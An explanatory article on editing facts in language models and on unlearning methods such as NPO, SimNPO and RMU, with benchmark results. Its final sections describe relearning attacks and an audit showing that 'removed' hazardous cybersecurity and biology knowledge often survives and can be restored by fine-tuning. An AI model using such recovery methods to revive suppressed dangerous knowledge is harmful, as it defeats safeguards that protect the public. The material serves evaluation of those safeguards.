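A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy and stop saying that a visitor to Paris can climb it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls such consequences ripple effects and introduces a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. Prominent editing methods often failed to update the related facts. A simple alternative, putting the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights, scored best.

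*RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists the benchmark's six categories, which the Eiffel Tower can illustrate:

| Category | Example of what a consistent edit should do |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | A list of landmarks in Rome now includes the tower |
| Compositionality I | The country where the tower stands becomes Italy |
| Compositionality II | The tower named after Gustave Eiffel is in Rome |
| Subject aliasing | "The Iron Lady", a nickname for the tower, is in Rome |
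| Preservation | If an edit adds one more architect, the model still names the others |
| Relation specificity | The tower's height stays the same |

*RIPPLECOT* reports that models do worst on the two compositionality categories, which need two steps of reasoning. In other tests with up to four steps, performance generally falls as the number of steps rises. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead describes logical generalisation as the hardest category.

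A likely reason for these failures is that ROME and MEMIT choose the new value using one type of prompt and attach it to the key for the subject's name. A question that refers to the tower indirectly may not produce that key in the edited layer. Even when it does, the model must still combine "Rome" with separate knowledge about Italy.

Edits can also change facts that should stay the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes these unwanted effects mainly to correlations in the model's internal representations. *ChainEdit* describes research that analyses the wanted effects on related facts using the similarity between their gradients and those of the edited fact. Both ideas fit the formula for overlapping keys, since an edit affects facts whose keys share directions with the edited key, whether or not they follow logically from the edit.

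### Damage that accumulates

MEMIT handled 10,000 facts well because it solved for all of them together. But facts go out of date at different times, so developers need to edit the same model repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this by using MEMIT to edit 2,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J, one at a time. The model's neighbourhood score fell continuously. GPT-J forgot just over a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME, and a single MEMIT edit was also less likely to disable the model, but both methods eventually led to catastrophic forgetting.

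The small side effects of many edits can add up to a large one. Suppose each edit shifts the output for an unrelated key by 1 per cent of the size of a typical correction. After 1,000 edits, the total shift is about 32 per cent of a typical correction if the shifts point in random directions, because they partly cancel. If they all point the same way, the total is ten times a typical correction.

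Earlier edits are especially vulnerable to later ones, because C₀ represents keys from ordinary text and gives little protection to inserted facts. For example, an edit about the Louvre could partly undo an earlier one about the Eiffel Tower. The editor can reduce this problem by adding the keys of all earlier edits to C₀, which researchers call history-aware editing.

In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) made single edits in sequence to three models. After 300 CounterFact edits, most methods still had high success scores. After 5,000, the methods that ignored earlier edits scored zero or almost zero on all three models, and the models had also lost their general language ability.

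### Protecting keys with a projection

*AlphaEdit* (2024) aims to prevent leaks to protected keys altogether. If the columns of K₀ are the protected keys, an edit leaves their outputs unchanged when

ΔK₀ = 0

This means that every row of Δ is at right angles to every protected key. Such rows make up the null space. AlphaEdit constructs a matrix P that removes from any vector the part that lies along the protected keys, so PK₀ = 0. Any change of the form Δ̃P, where Δ̃ is an arbitrary matrix, then has no effect on those keys. For a single edit, the smallest change of this kind that returns v* for k is

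Δ = (v* − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ / ‖Pk‖²

In the two-key example, protecting k' = (0.6, 0.8) gives a P with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Multiplying P by k = (1, 0) gives (0.64, −0.48), which has a squared length of 0.64. Dividing by 0.64 gives (1, −0.75), the same row that protected k' earlier but required a 25 per cent larger change.

For two keys of length 1 with overlap c, the change grows by a factor of

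1/√(1 − c²)

An overlap of 0.6 gives 1.25, 0.9 gives about 2.3, and 0.99 gives about 7.1. A larger change can do more damage to any unprotected key. With many protected keys, c is the length of the part of k that lies in the space they span. If c is 1, no protected edit exists.

The full method minimises three terms:

‖(W + Δ̃P)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖Δ̃PK_p‖² + λ‖Δ̃P‖²

The first term inserts the new facts, whose keys and values are K₁ and V₁. The second protects the keys K_p of earlier edits, and the third limits the size of the change, which makes the edit fall slightly short of its target. In the two-key example, λ = 0.16 would produce 0.64/(0.64 + 0.16), or 80 per cent, of the correction.

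### Is the null space really empty?

The guarantee depends on finding directions that no protected key uses. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) explain in *EvoEdit* that editors usually estimate K₀ from a large sample, such as 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Such a sample has many more keys than the matrix has input dimensions, so its keys may leave no direction unused.

Liu and colleagues point out that K₀K₀ᵀ is typically full rank, so the protected keys use every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit gets around this by ignoring any use below a threshold, such as 0.02. The resulting null space is only approximate, so each edit slightly changes the layer's outputs for the protected keys. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3, this leakage kept growing and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which offers no guarantee of leaving those outputs unchanged.

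Liu and colleagues' method, BetaEdit, restores MEMIT's penalty on changes to old outputs, which AlphaEdit had dropped as unnecessary. It also adds earlier edits to the set of protected keys and recalculates P about every 1,000 edits. The table shows percentage success scores on CounterFact after edits made one at a time. All three methods were history-aware and scored above 96 per cent after 300 edits.

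| Method | Qwen3-4B: 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits | GPT-J: 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits | Llama 3 8B: 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 85.3 | 0 | 74.5 | 27.2 | 87.1 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 0 | 0 | 95.9 | 82.6 | 0 | 0 |
| BetaEdit | 90.3 | 78.5 | 96.6 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 73.2 |

AlphaEdit collapsed before MEMIT on two of the three models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its projection protects the model. Removing either of BetaEdit's additions reduced success on CounterFact to zero on the same two models, even at 5,000 edits, but had much less effect on GPT-J.

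BetaEdit still does considerable damage close to the edited facts. After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 scored 57.4 per cent on MMLU, so its general knowledge was largely intact, but its neighbourhood score had fallen from 21.8 to 10.2 per cent. Qwen3-4B's neighbourhood score fell from 14.0 to 3.8 per cent.

The method also depends on editing at the subject's name. When the team used the last token of the prompt instead, success on Llama 3 fell from 96.8 to 54.7 per cent after 300 edits. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so their keys overlap heavily. Several edits to one subject could also conflict because their keys would overlap.

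*EvoEdit* also targets AlphaEdit's fixed projection. After each batch of edits, it finds the directions that the new keys use and subtracts them from the projection matrix P, which avoids recalculating all of P. Each subtraction leaves fewer directions available for later edits.

Even an exact null space would not protect a model when several organisations combine their edits. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) merged 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL from ten parties, using a rule designed for MEMIT. Edit success fell to 79.7 per cent, compared with 97.1 per cent when one party made all the edits. The rule multiplies each party's update by a matrix that can move the update out of the null space. A merging rule designed for AlphaEdit repaired most of the damage.

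### How much does the projection contribute?

After 1,000 CounterFact edits in sequence on Llama 3, AlphaEdit had a success score of 99.8 per cent, compared with 48.0 per cent for MEMIT run without a record of earlier edits. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of AlphaEdit accounted for the difference in *FisherEdit*.

They found that its projection had little effect. Only a few dozen directions in the edited layer of Llama 3 exceeded the threshold, so P was almost the identity matrix and left most edits nearly unchanged. When they switched off only the projection, all three scores stayed about the same over most of the range of λ they tried. Changing λ, which limits the size of the edit, made a large difference.

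A lower threshold makes the projection remove more directions. This raised the neighbourhood score but sharply lowered the success and paraphrase scores, because storing the new fact also requires some of those directions. These results are compatible with those in *BetaEdit*. The protected keys use nearly all directions a little and a few dozen strongly, so AlphaEdit either protects very little or leaves too little room for edits.

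Yang and colleagues replace AlphaEdit's projection with a penalty on each weight's movement, scaled by its Fisher information, the measure of sensitivity that elastic weight consolidation uses. On Llama 3, their method averages 88.8 per cent over the three scores, compared with 87.7 per cent for AlphaEdit. A version that penalises all weights equally also averages 87.7 per cent, so simply limiting the size of the change while protecting earlier edits does as well as AlphaEdit's projection.

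The Fisher weighting mainly helps preserve neighbouring facts. It raised the neighbourhood score from 72.2 to 75.7 per cent, while random weights made all three scores worse. The advantage is modest, and these tests stop at 1,000 edits. Both methods did much worse at keeping other answers unchanged on questions from RippleEdits. With Olmo 3 7B, an open model, AlphaEdit scored 33.4 per cent and FisherEdit 42.3 per cent. A method that inserted hardly any of the new facts scored 82.6 per cent, which suggests that the successful edits changed many other answers.

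### Repeating the AlphaEdit experiments

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the original code. With 2,000 edits in batches of 100, they got success, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores very similar to the original results on all three original models. On Llama 3, the neighbourhood score fell from 89.5 to 69.0 per cent, even though the method is supposed to leave existing knowledge alone.

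They then continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives success scores on CounterFact, in per cent:

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

This study used the looser scoring rule, so values near 50 per cent are about what a collapsed model would get by chance. GPT-J's recovery is odd, since further editing shouldn't repair a broken model. Suresh and Hariharan say it could be an error in the evaluation. *BetaEdit* makes this more plausible, because it reports that AlphaEdit still had a success score of 95.9 per cent on GPT-J after 5,000 edits.

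Llama 3's general abilities declined more clearly. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on a reading comprehension test fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its performance on a test of when to refuse requests also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but not on two other newer models. On Gemma 2, the success score reached only 45.3 per cent. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a step in that model that rescales the output of the feed-forward component, so that a change in the weights no longer has the calculated effect. On Phi-3, the score barely changed, but the test may not suit that model, because the unedited Phi-3 gave "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly equal probability in a simple check.

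The study could not reproduce the original scores for the quality of generated text. Edited models often wrote incoherently, even when their success scores were high. Replacing a faulty text-generation function seemed to fix the unedited models but not the edited ones. The researchers could not determine whether the remaining problem came from the code or from the edits.

### Keeping the weights from growing

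Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, traced the collapse to the growth of the edited weights. With MEMIT's formula, an edit with correction r and key k changes the matrix by

r kᵀ(kkᵀ + C₀)⁻¹

If the size of each correction is limited, the change each edit makes to the weights is limited too. The limit on the total change grows in proportion to the number of edits, so a thousand edits can change the weights by up to a thousand times the maximum for one edit.

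History-aware editing adds the keys of all earlier edits inside the brackets. That sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of edits, t, so the limit on the size of each new change shrinks as 1/t. The limit on the total change is therefore proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which grows only as fast as the logarithm of t. When an editor solves for all edits together, the corrections and the sum in the brackets grow at the same rate, so the total change stays below a fixed limit.

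The team found a way to get the result of editing everything together while receiving the facts one at a time. In its simplest form, the update is

W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

Here W is the current matrix, and A is C₀ plus the sum of kkᵀ over every edited key, including the new one. The editor calculates k and v with the original model, so earlier edits don't distort the new target. Wk includes any change those edits have already made to the output for this key. The editor has to store A and the original weights, but not every past fact.

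With this method, MEMIT remained usable on Qwen3-8B through 10,000 single edits:

| CounterFact edits | Success | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

The overall size of the weight matrix in layer 4 still rose from 170 to 212 between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, though the increase per thousand edits slowed from 7 to 3. The fixed limit also assumes that keys and corrections stay bounded, but Liu and colleagues note that both can grow with the weights when a model is close to collapse.

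The method exactly matches editing everything together for a single layer, or for several layers with independent targets. MEMIT normally edits its layers in order, so each edit alters the keys of the layers above, and the match becomes approximate. The method also inherits MEMIT's difficulty with reworded prompts. After 10,000 edits, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer to 91.3 per cent of the edited CounterFact prompts but only 49.0 per cent of their paraphrases. On zsRE, the paraphrase score was 84.5 per cent.

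## How is a trained model made to forget a topic?

An editor needs a key for the subject and a new value to attach to it to rewrite a fact. A topic such as virology covers thousands of facts about many subjects, and a developer removing it usually has no new answers to replace them with. Most removal methods therefore use gradient descent to minimize F(θ) + λ · R(θ), where F is the forget loss and R is the retain loss. The methods differ mainly in their choice of F.

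### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget loss is the ordinary prediction loss with its sign reversed:

F = average of log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer in the forget set. Lowering F raises the ordinary loss, so researchers call the method gradient ascent. It is meant to undo the training that made these answers more probable, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, points out that it does not reverse that training. Each training step's effect depended on the weights at that moment, and later steps built on it.

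In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget facts about invented authors. The model's general ability soon fell to zero and it began to write gibberish. It briefly came to resemble a model trained without those facts, then became less like it. In the smallest task, the best result came after only six training steps. A developer could try to stop at the best step, but that step varied between tasks without a clear pattern.

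Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds the ordinary loss on a retain set to the ascent term. This helps, but *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes evidence that the ascent term tends to dominate the updates, so general performance still declines.

### Making the gradient fade

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to prevent this collapse. They adapted it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference alignment. NPO treats each answer in the forget set as the rejected reply of a pair that has no preferred reply. Its loss is

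F = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the original model's probability for the answer and β is a positive constant. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of log p, as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

The weight starts at 1, when p equals p₀, and approaches zero as the answer becomes unlikely. If β is very small, the weight stays close to 1 for longer and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

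Weighted gradient ascent, from *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), uses a simpler weight, w = p^α, where p is the probability of a single token. NPO gives the whole answer one weight, but this method weights each token separately, so it can stop lowering the probability of tokens that are already unlikely while it continues with the others.

A one-token answer shows the difference. Suppose its probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the token's score, and that this probability was originally 0.9. The table gives the size of the gradient with respect to s, which measures how hard each method pushes the score down, for β = 1 and α = 1, with the weight treated as fixed during each step.

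| Current probability p | Gradient ascent: 1 − p | NPO: w(1 − p) | Weighted gradient ascent: p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0022 | 0.0010 |

Gradient ascent takes its largest steps when the answer's probability is already close to zero. If each step lowers s by the amount in the table, two or three steps take the probability from 0.01 to 0.001, and another two or three take it to 0.0001. NPO needs about 400 steps for the first drop and about 4,000 for the second. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple classifier, where the distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

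The extra push does little good, because the model already almost never gives the answer, but it keeps moving weights that other knowledge shares.

### SimNPO

NPO measures progress by comparing the model with the original. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that this distributes the unlearning effort badly across answers. Suppose two answers now have a probability of 0.1, but the first started at 0.9 and the second at 0.2. With β = 1, NPO gives the first a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 0.67. It therefore pushes harder against the second answer, which the model had memorised less well, even though both are now equally likely.

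The weight also gives no protection early in unlearning, because it starts at 1 for every answer. NPO behaves much like gradient ascent at this stage, which is when Fan and colleagues found that it damaged general ability most.

Their alternative, SimNPO, removes the original model from the loss and takes account of the answer's length. In its usual form, for an answer of n tokens, the loss is

F = (2/β) × average of log(1 + p^(β/n))

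The quantity p^(1/n) is the typical probability per token. The weight on the gradient becomes

w = (1/n) × 2p^(β/n) / (1 + p^(β/n))

If the typical probability per token is 0.9 and β is 1, a five-token answer gets a weight of 0.19 and a 20-token answer gets 0.047. Log p is a sum over all the tokens, so dividing by n stops long answers from dominating the update. This addresses a weakness in NPO, which the team had measured to forget short answers less successfully than long ones.

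### Misdirecting activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes what happens inside the network and does not directly penalise the answer's probability. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed it to remove hazardous knowledge. Its two losses are

F = average of ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖²

R = average of ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

where h is the activation at a chosen layer and h₀ is the original model's activation for the same text. The vector u is random and stays fixed during training, and the constant c sets how long the target vector is. The first loss pulls the activations for all forget-set text towards one meaningless point. The second keeps the activations for other text where they were.

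If the training succeeds, later layers receive nearly the same vector for every question about the forbidden topic, so they have little information with which to tell the questions apart. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a natural stopping point, because the loss F is zero when the activations reach c·u.

The method can still cause damage when the two kinds of text produce similar activations. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations regardless of which features they contain, including features shared with useful knowledge. Wang and colleagues found that a middle layer worked better than an early or late one, and that a badly chosen c could have the opposite of the intended effect.

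Developers can also use the ordinary prediction loss to train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set. This is less likely to harm the model's fluency than gradient ascent, but it doesn't directly penalise the old answers. In tests by Wang and colleagues, answers often remained as easy to extract as before, or became easier. Developers need separate tests to find out whether the knowledge survives the other methods.

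### Three benchmarks

**TOFU**, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, uses 200 invented authors, each with 20 question-and-answer pairs written by GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. Because the authors are invented, retraining a model for comparison takes little compute.

TOFU measures removal mainly by "forget quality", which is the p-value of a statistical test. For each question, researchers calculate a truth ratio, which compares the model's probabilities for wrong answers with its probability for a correct one. The test compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the retrained model. Researchers usually count a p-value above 0.05 as a success. This is a lenient standard, because a high p-value means only that the test did not find a difference.

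By this measure, NPO was a large advance in 2024. Zhang and colleagues reported that only versions of NPO passed at forgetting 5 per cent of the authors, and only NPO with a retain loss passed at 10 per cent while keeping most of the model's general ability. With more weight on the retain loss, it also passed at 50 and 90 per cent.

**MUSE** (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) tests the removal of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, checking separately whether the model can recite the text and whether it can answer questions about the content. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, NPO cut the recitation score on news from 58.3 to 2.5 but the knowledge score only from 62.9 to 56.9. A model retrained without the articles scored 20.8 on recitation and 33.3 on knowledge, so NPO had removed more of the wording than necessary but much too little of the knowledge.

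**WMDP**, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions measure hazardous knowledge indirectly, and its creators removed sensitive information before publishing them. A model that guesses among four options should score about 25 per cent, so researchers look for a score close to that after unlearning. Developers usually test general ability with MMLU.

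Unlike the other two benchmarks, WMDP tests knowledge that the model learned in its general training. This is closer to the problem developers face, but retraining a model without that knowledge for comparison would take a lot of compute. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) uses a score that penalises accuracy either above or below chance, which is 25 per cent. This is sensible because a model that scores well below chance must still be using some information about the right answers to avoid them.

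### Damage near the target

TOFU also tests three kinds of knowledge the model should keep: the invented authors not chosen for removal, real authors, and general facts about the world. The table shows Fan and colleagues' results after removing 5 per cent of the invented authors from Llama-2-7B-chat. The three middle columns show how much of each correct answer's wording the model reproduces, on a scale from 0 to 1.

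| Model | Forget quality | Retained invented authors | Real authors | World facts | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | near 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | near 0 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| "I don't know" training | near 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
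| NPO | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

With NPO, the model kept almost all its world facts but reproduced only about half as much of the answers about the retained authors. The retrained model scored 0.97 on those authors, so removing the others did not have to cause this loss. SimNPO did only slightly better. With GradDiff, the damage shrank more gradually as the subject got further from the target.

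The overall utility score hides most of this. It is the harmonic mean of nine measurements, three for each kind of knowledge. Under NPO, it fell only from 0.62 to 0.57, because some measurements for real authors and world facts rose and partly offset the large fall for the retained authors.

Unlike the other subjects, the retained authors resemble the forgotten ones, and the model learned about them in a short fine-tuning run, whereas it learned world facts from a huge amount of text. It had also memorised the wording of the answers, and a changed phrase lowers this score even if the fact is still right. The drop from 0.98 to 0.47 therefore probably overstates how many facts the model lost.

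Similar damage occurs in MUSE, where the retain set for the Harry Potter task is fan-written encyclopedia pages about the same books. The model's score on questions about those pages was 67.0 before unlearning and 74.5 after retraining without the novels. It fell to 0.1 with GradDiff, 23.7 with NPO and 48.3 with SimNPO. *EvoMU* (2026) likewise found that several methods removed the novels but severely damaged the model's knowledge of the encyclopedia pages.

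### What the retain set protects

If Fan and colleagues had tested only world facts, NPO would have seemed almost harmless. The choice of retain set also affects the result of training, because it determines which knowledge the method is meant to protect.

For WMDP's biology task, the forget set contains the scientific papers that the question writers used. According to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), the retain set consists of general biology papers, filtered by keyword to exclude topics related to the questions. Training on the retain set is meant to preserve ordinary biology knowledge. However, the filter also excludes harmless work on the same viruses and laboratory methods, and unlearning is most likely to damage knowledge of these topics.

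Retain sets differ between papers. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) trains on the general biology papers and on general computer-science passages. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) and *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) use Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Wikitext represents general English well, but it contains far less specialist biology than the biology papers, so it provides little training signal for keeping the biology that a medical researcher might need.

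The overall MMLU score may not reveal a loss of related knowledge. If a model's accuracy in one of the 57 subjects fell from 60 per cent to the chance level of 25 per cent, the overall score would fall by only about 0.6 points, assuming that subject has an average number of questions. Two methods with the same WMDP and MMLU scores could therefore leave very different amounts of related knowledge. A fair comparison needs the same retain set for both methods and a separate test of general biology.

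Increasing the weight on the retain loss doesn't always reduce forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues raised this weight from 0 to 2 in the 10 per cent TOFU task, both general ability and forget quality improved. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of a normal answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent but wrong answers, as a retrained model would. Raising the weight further to 5 lowered forget quality.

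Wang and colleagues compared three ways to use the retain set with NPO. A KL penalty protected other knowledge better than ordinary training on that set. Holding activations in place, as RMU does, gave unstable results.

### Which method works best?

Wang and colleagues also compared the forget losses themselves, each with a KL penalty. The table shows their results for removing 10 per cent of the TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B. They measured extraction strength, which is higher when the model needs less of an answer to complete the rest exactly. It should be low for forgotten authors and high for retained ones.

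| Method | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Weighted gradient ascent was clearly best here. NPO made the model about as bad at recalling the retained authors as the forgotten ones. But NPO did better on another measure, forget quality, when the team removed 5 per cent of the authors, although neither method came close to passing the test. Fan and colleagues had reported that NPO passed comfortably on the same task with a similar model. The two teams used different training lengths and retain losses, so a published score depends on the settings as much as on the method.

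Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tried to make the comparison fairer by giving each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU. They scored forgetting, general ability and privacy. The privacy score is high when an outsider's tests for whether the forget set was in the training data give the same results as they would on a retrained model. The table shows four of the methods.

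| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

SimNPO ranked first because its forgetting score was almost the same as the retrained model's. NPO and GradDiff overshot that score by making the answers unnaturally unlikely, which can reveal that the answers were once in the training data. This is a failure if the aim is to comply with a deletion request, but a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge may care much less about it.

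The overall score is a harmonic mean, so one very low value pulls it down sharply. Without the privacy score, the same calculation would rank GradDiff first with 0.87 and SimNPO sixth of eight with 0.48. Dorna and colleagues warn that rankings vary greatly with how the scores are combined. They also tuned the methods only for forgetting and utility, and did not include weighted gradient ascent.

For hazardous knowledge, the best comparison is *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, in which Fan and colleagues tested 12 methods on WMDP's biology questions with Llama 3 8B Instruct. They averaged results from multiple-choice and written answers. RMU and related methods had the best overall trade-off, followed by methods that teach refusals, then methods such as NPO that lower the probability of the text to be forgotten. SimNPO was the best of this last group. DPO, which trained the model to prefer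 refusals over the original answers, kept the model's written-answer abilities close to their original level. Multiple-choice tests had not shown this advantage.

RMU may do better on WMDP because of the subject matter. In TOFU, the forgotten and retained texts are both short biographies of invented writers, so they probably produce similar activations, and changing one set is likely to disturb the other. Papers on dangerous pathogens are easier to distinguish from ordinary text. This explanation would fit the controlled experiment on entanglement, where RMU and weighted gradient ascent did less damage to retained knowledge in models that stored biology more separately.

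Papers on newer methods report further gains. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* reports the best overall TOFU score under the OpenUnlearning procedure, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports lower WMDP scores than RMU with slightly higher MMLU scores on two larger models. Each paper tests its own method. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* uses a comparison rule that others could adopt. It considers only versions of each model that keep at least 95 per cent of their original utility, then chooses the one that forgets most. This rule still protects only what the utility test measures, and for WMDP that test is again MMLU.

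### Removing concepts from image generators

Developers also remove concepts from image generators, such as nudity or an artist's style. Many of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step, guided by the prompt. In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned such a model so that its noise estimate for an unwanted concept moved towards ε(no prompt) − η(ε(concept) − ε(no prompt)), where ε is the original model's noise estimate and η sets the strength of the removal. The difference multiplied by η is the change that the concept's name normally makes to the estimate, so subtracting it steers the picture away from the concept. The side effects resemble those in language models. Removing one painter's style can alter pictures in similar styles, and more complete removal tends to interfere more with other concepts.

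## Is the forgotten knowledge gone or only hidden?

A model that scores at chance on questions about a topic it was trained to forget may have lost the knowledge or only suppressed it. A forget loss doesn't distinguish these cases, because it depends only on the model's outputs or its activations at one layer. When Li and colleagues introduced RMU, they interpreted its low WMDP scores as a sign that unlearning might reduce misuse, but the scores would be just as low if RMU had only suppressed the knowledge.

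To test whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed, researchers make a change that shouldn't restore knowledge the model has lost. They may reword the question, reset a few neurons or train the model briefly on other text. If the old answers return and the change can't have supplied them, the knowledge was still there. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence of removal, because another attempt might succeed. For example, some prompt-search methods seemed useless against unlearned models until researchers altered the methods slightly and recovered substantial accuracy.

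A model may also be able to infer a removed fact from related information it still stores, as Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. For example, a model that has lost a scientist's birthplace might work it out from her school and her parents' home town. A model retrained without the birthplace could do the same, so this isn't suppression in the usual sense. A careful test therefore needs facts that can't be inferred from anything else in the model.

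### Two ways to reach the same score

A very small model shows why retraining can reveal the difference. Suppose it answers many yes-or-no questions, and its probability for the right answer to question i is

pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−g·aᵢ))

Each number aᵢ stores one fact. The number g controls how strongly all the facts affect the output. At first g is 1 and every aᵢ is 4, so the model gives each right answer a probability of 0.98. A developer can suppress the facts by setting g to 0 or remove them by setting every aᵢ to 0. Either way, every probability becomes 0.5, so nobody can distinguish the two models by testing their answers.

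Now someone retrains each model on ten of the facts. In the suppressed model, the gradient for each aᵢ is proportional to g, which is zero, so the first step changes only g. Once g is back to about 1, the model answers every question correctly with a probability of about 0.98, including those left out of the retraining. In the other model, retraining rebuilds the ten facts one by one. For the remaining questions, aᵢ is still zero, so the probability of a correct answer stays at 0.5 whatever happens to g.

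Only the facts left out of the retraining distinguish the two cases. Both models end up answering the ten retrained questions well.

### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger built a test on this principle in October 2024. In it, an attacker already has some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on those facts, then tests it on other facts of the same kind that nobody could guess from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

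The result means little unless the two groups are independent, and *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes how the experiments tried to ensure this. In one dataset, the retraining questions and the test questions never share a subject. Another is a version of WMDP without repeated facts or questions that test a skill, since practising a skill on one question could help with the next. A third pairs random names with random years of birth, so one person's year gives no clue to another's. The models first had to be fine-tuned to learn these birth years, which was not necessary for the other datasets. The unlearning methods included RMU and GradDiff.

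The 88 per cent figure is a share of the earlier accuracy, which makes the recovery look somewhat more complete than it is. Suppose a model used to answer 50 per cent of a set of four-option questions correctly. Recovering 88 per cent of that accuracy means answering 44 per cent correctly. Guessing alone would give 25 per cent, so the model has regained 19 of the 25 points it used to have above chance, or 76 per cent. A model that guessed every answer would still appear to have recovered 50 per cent of its accuracy. Even so, a model that had truly lost the facts should have stayed close to chance on the second group.

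### An audit of 23 unlearned models

The relearning test shows that knowledge has survived but not what unlearning did to it. In a November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap examined neurons in 23 publicly available unlearned models and compared the models with the originals on WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Infobae reports that the unlearned models' accuracy on the standard test had dropped towards chance while their general performance held up, as it should after successful unlearning.

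In the standard test, the model sees four answers labelled A to D and picks a letter. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. For 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

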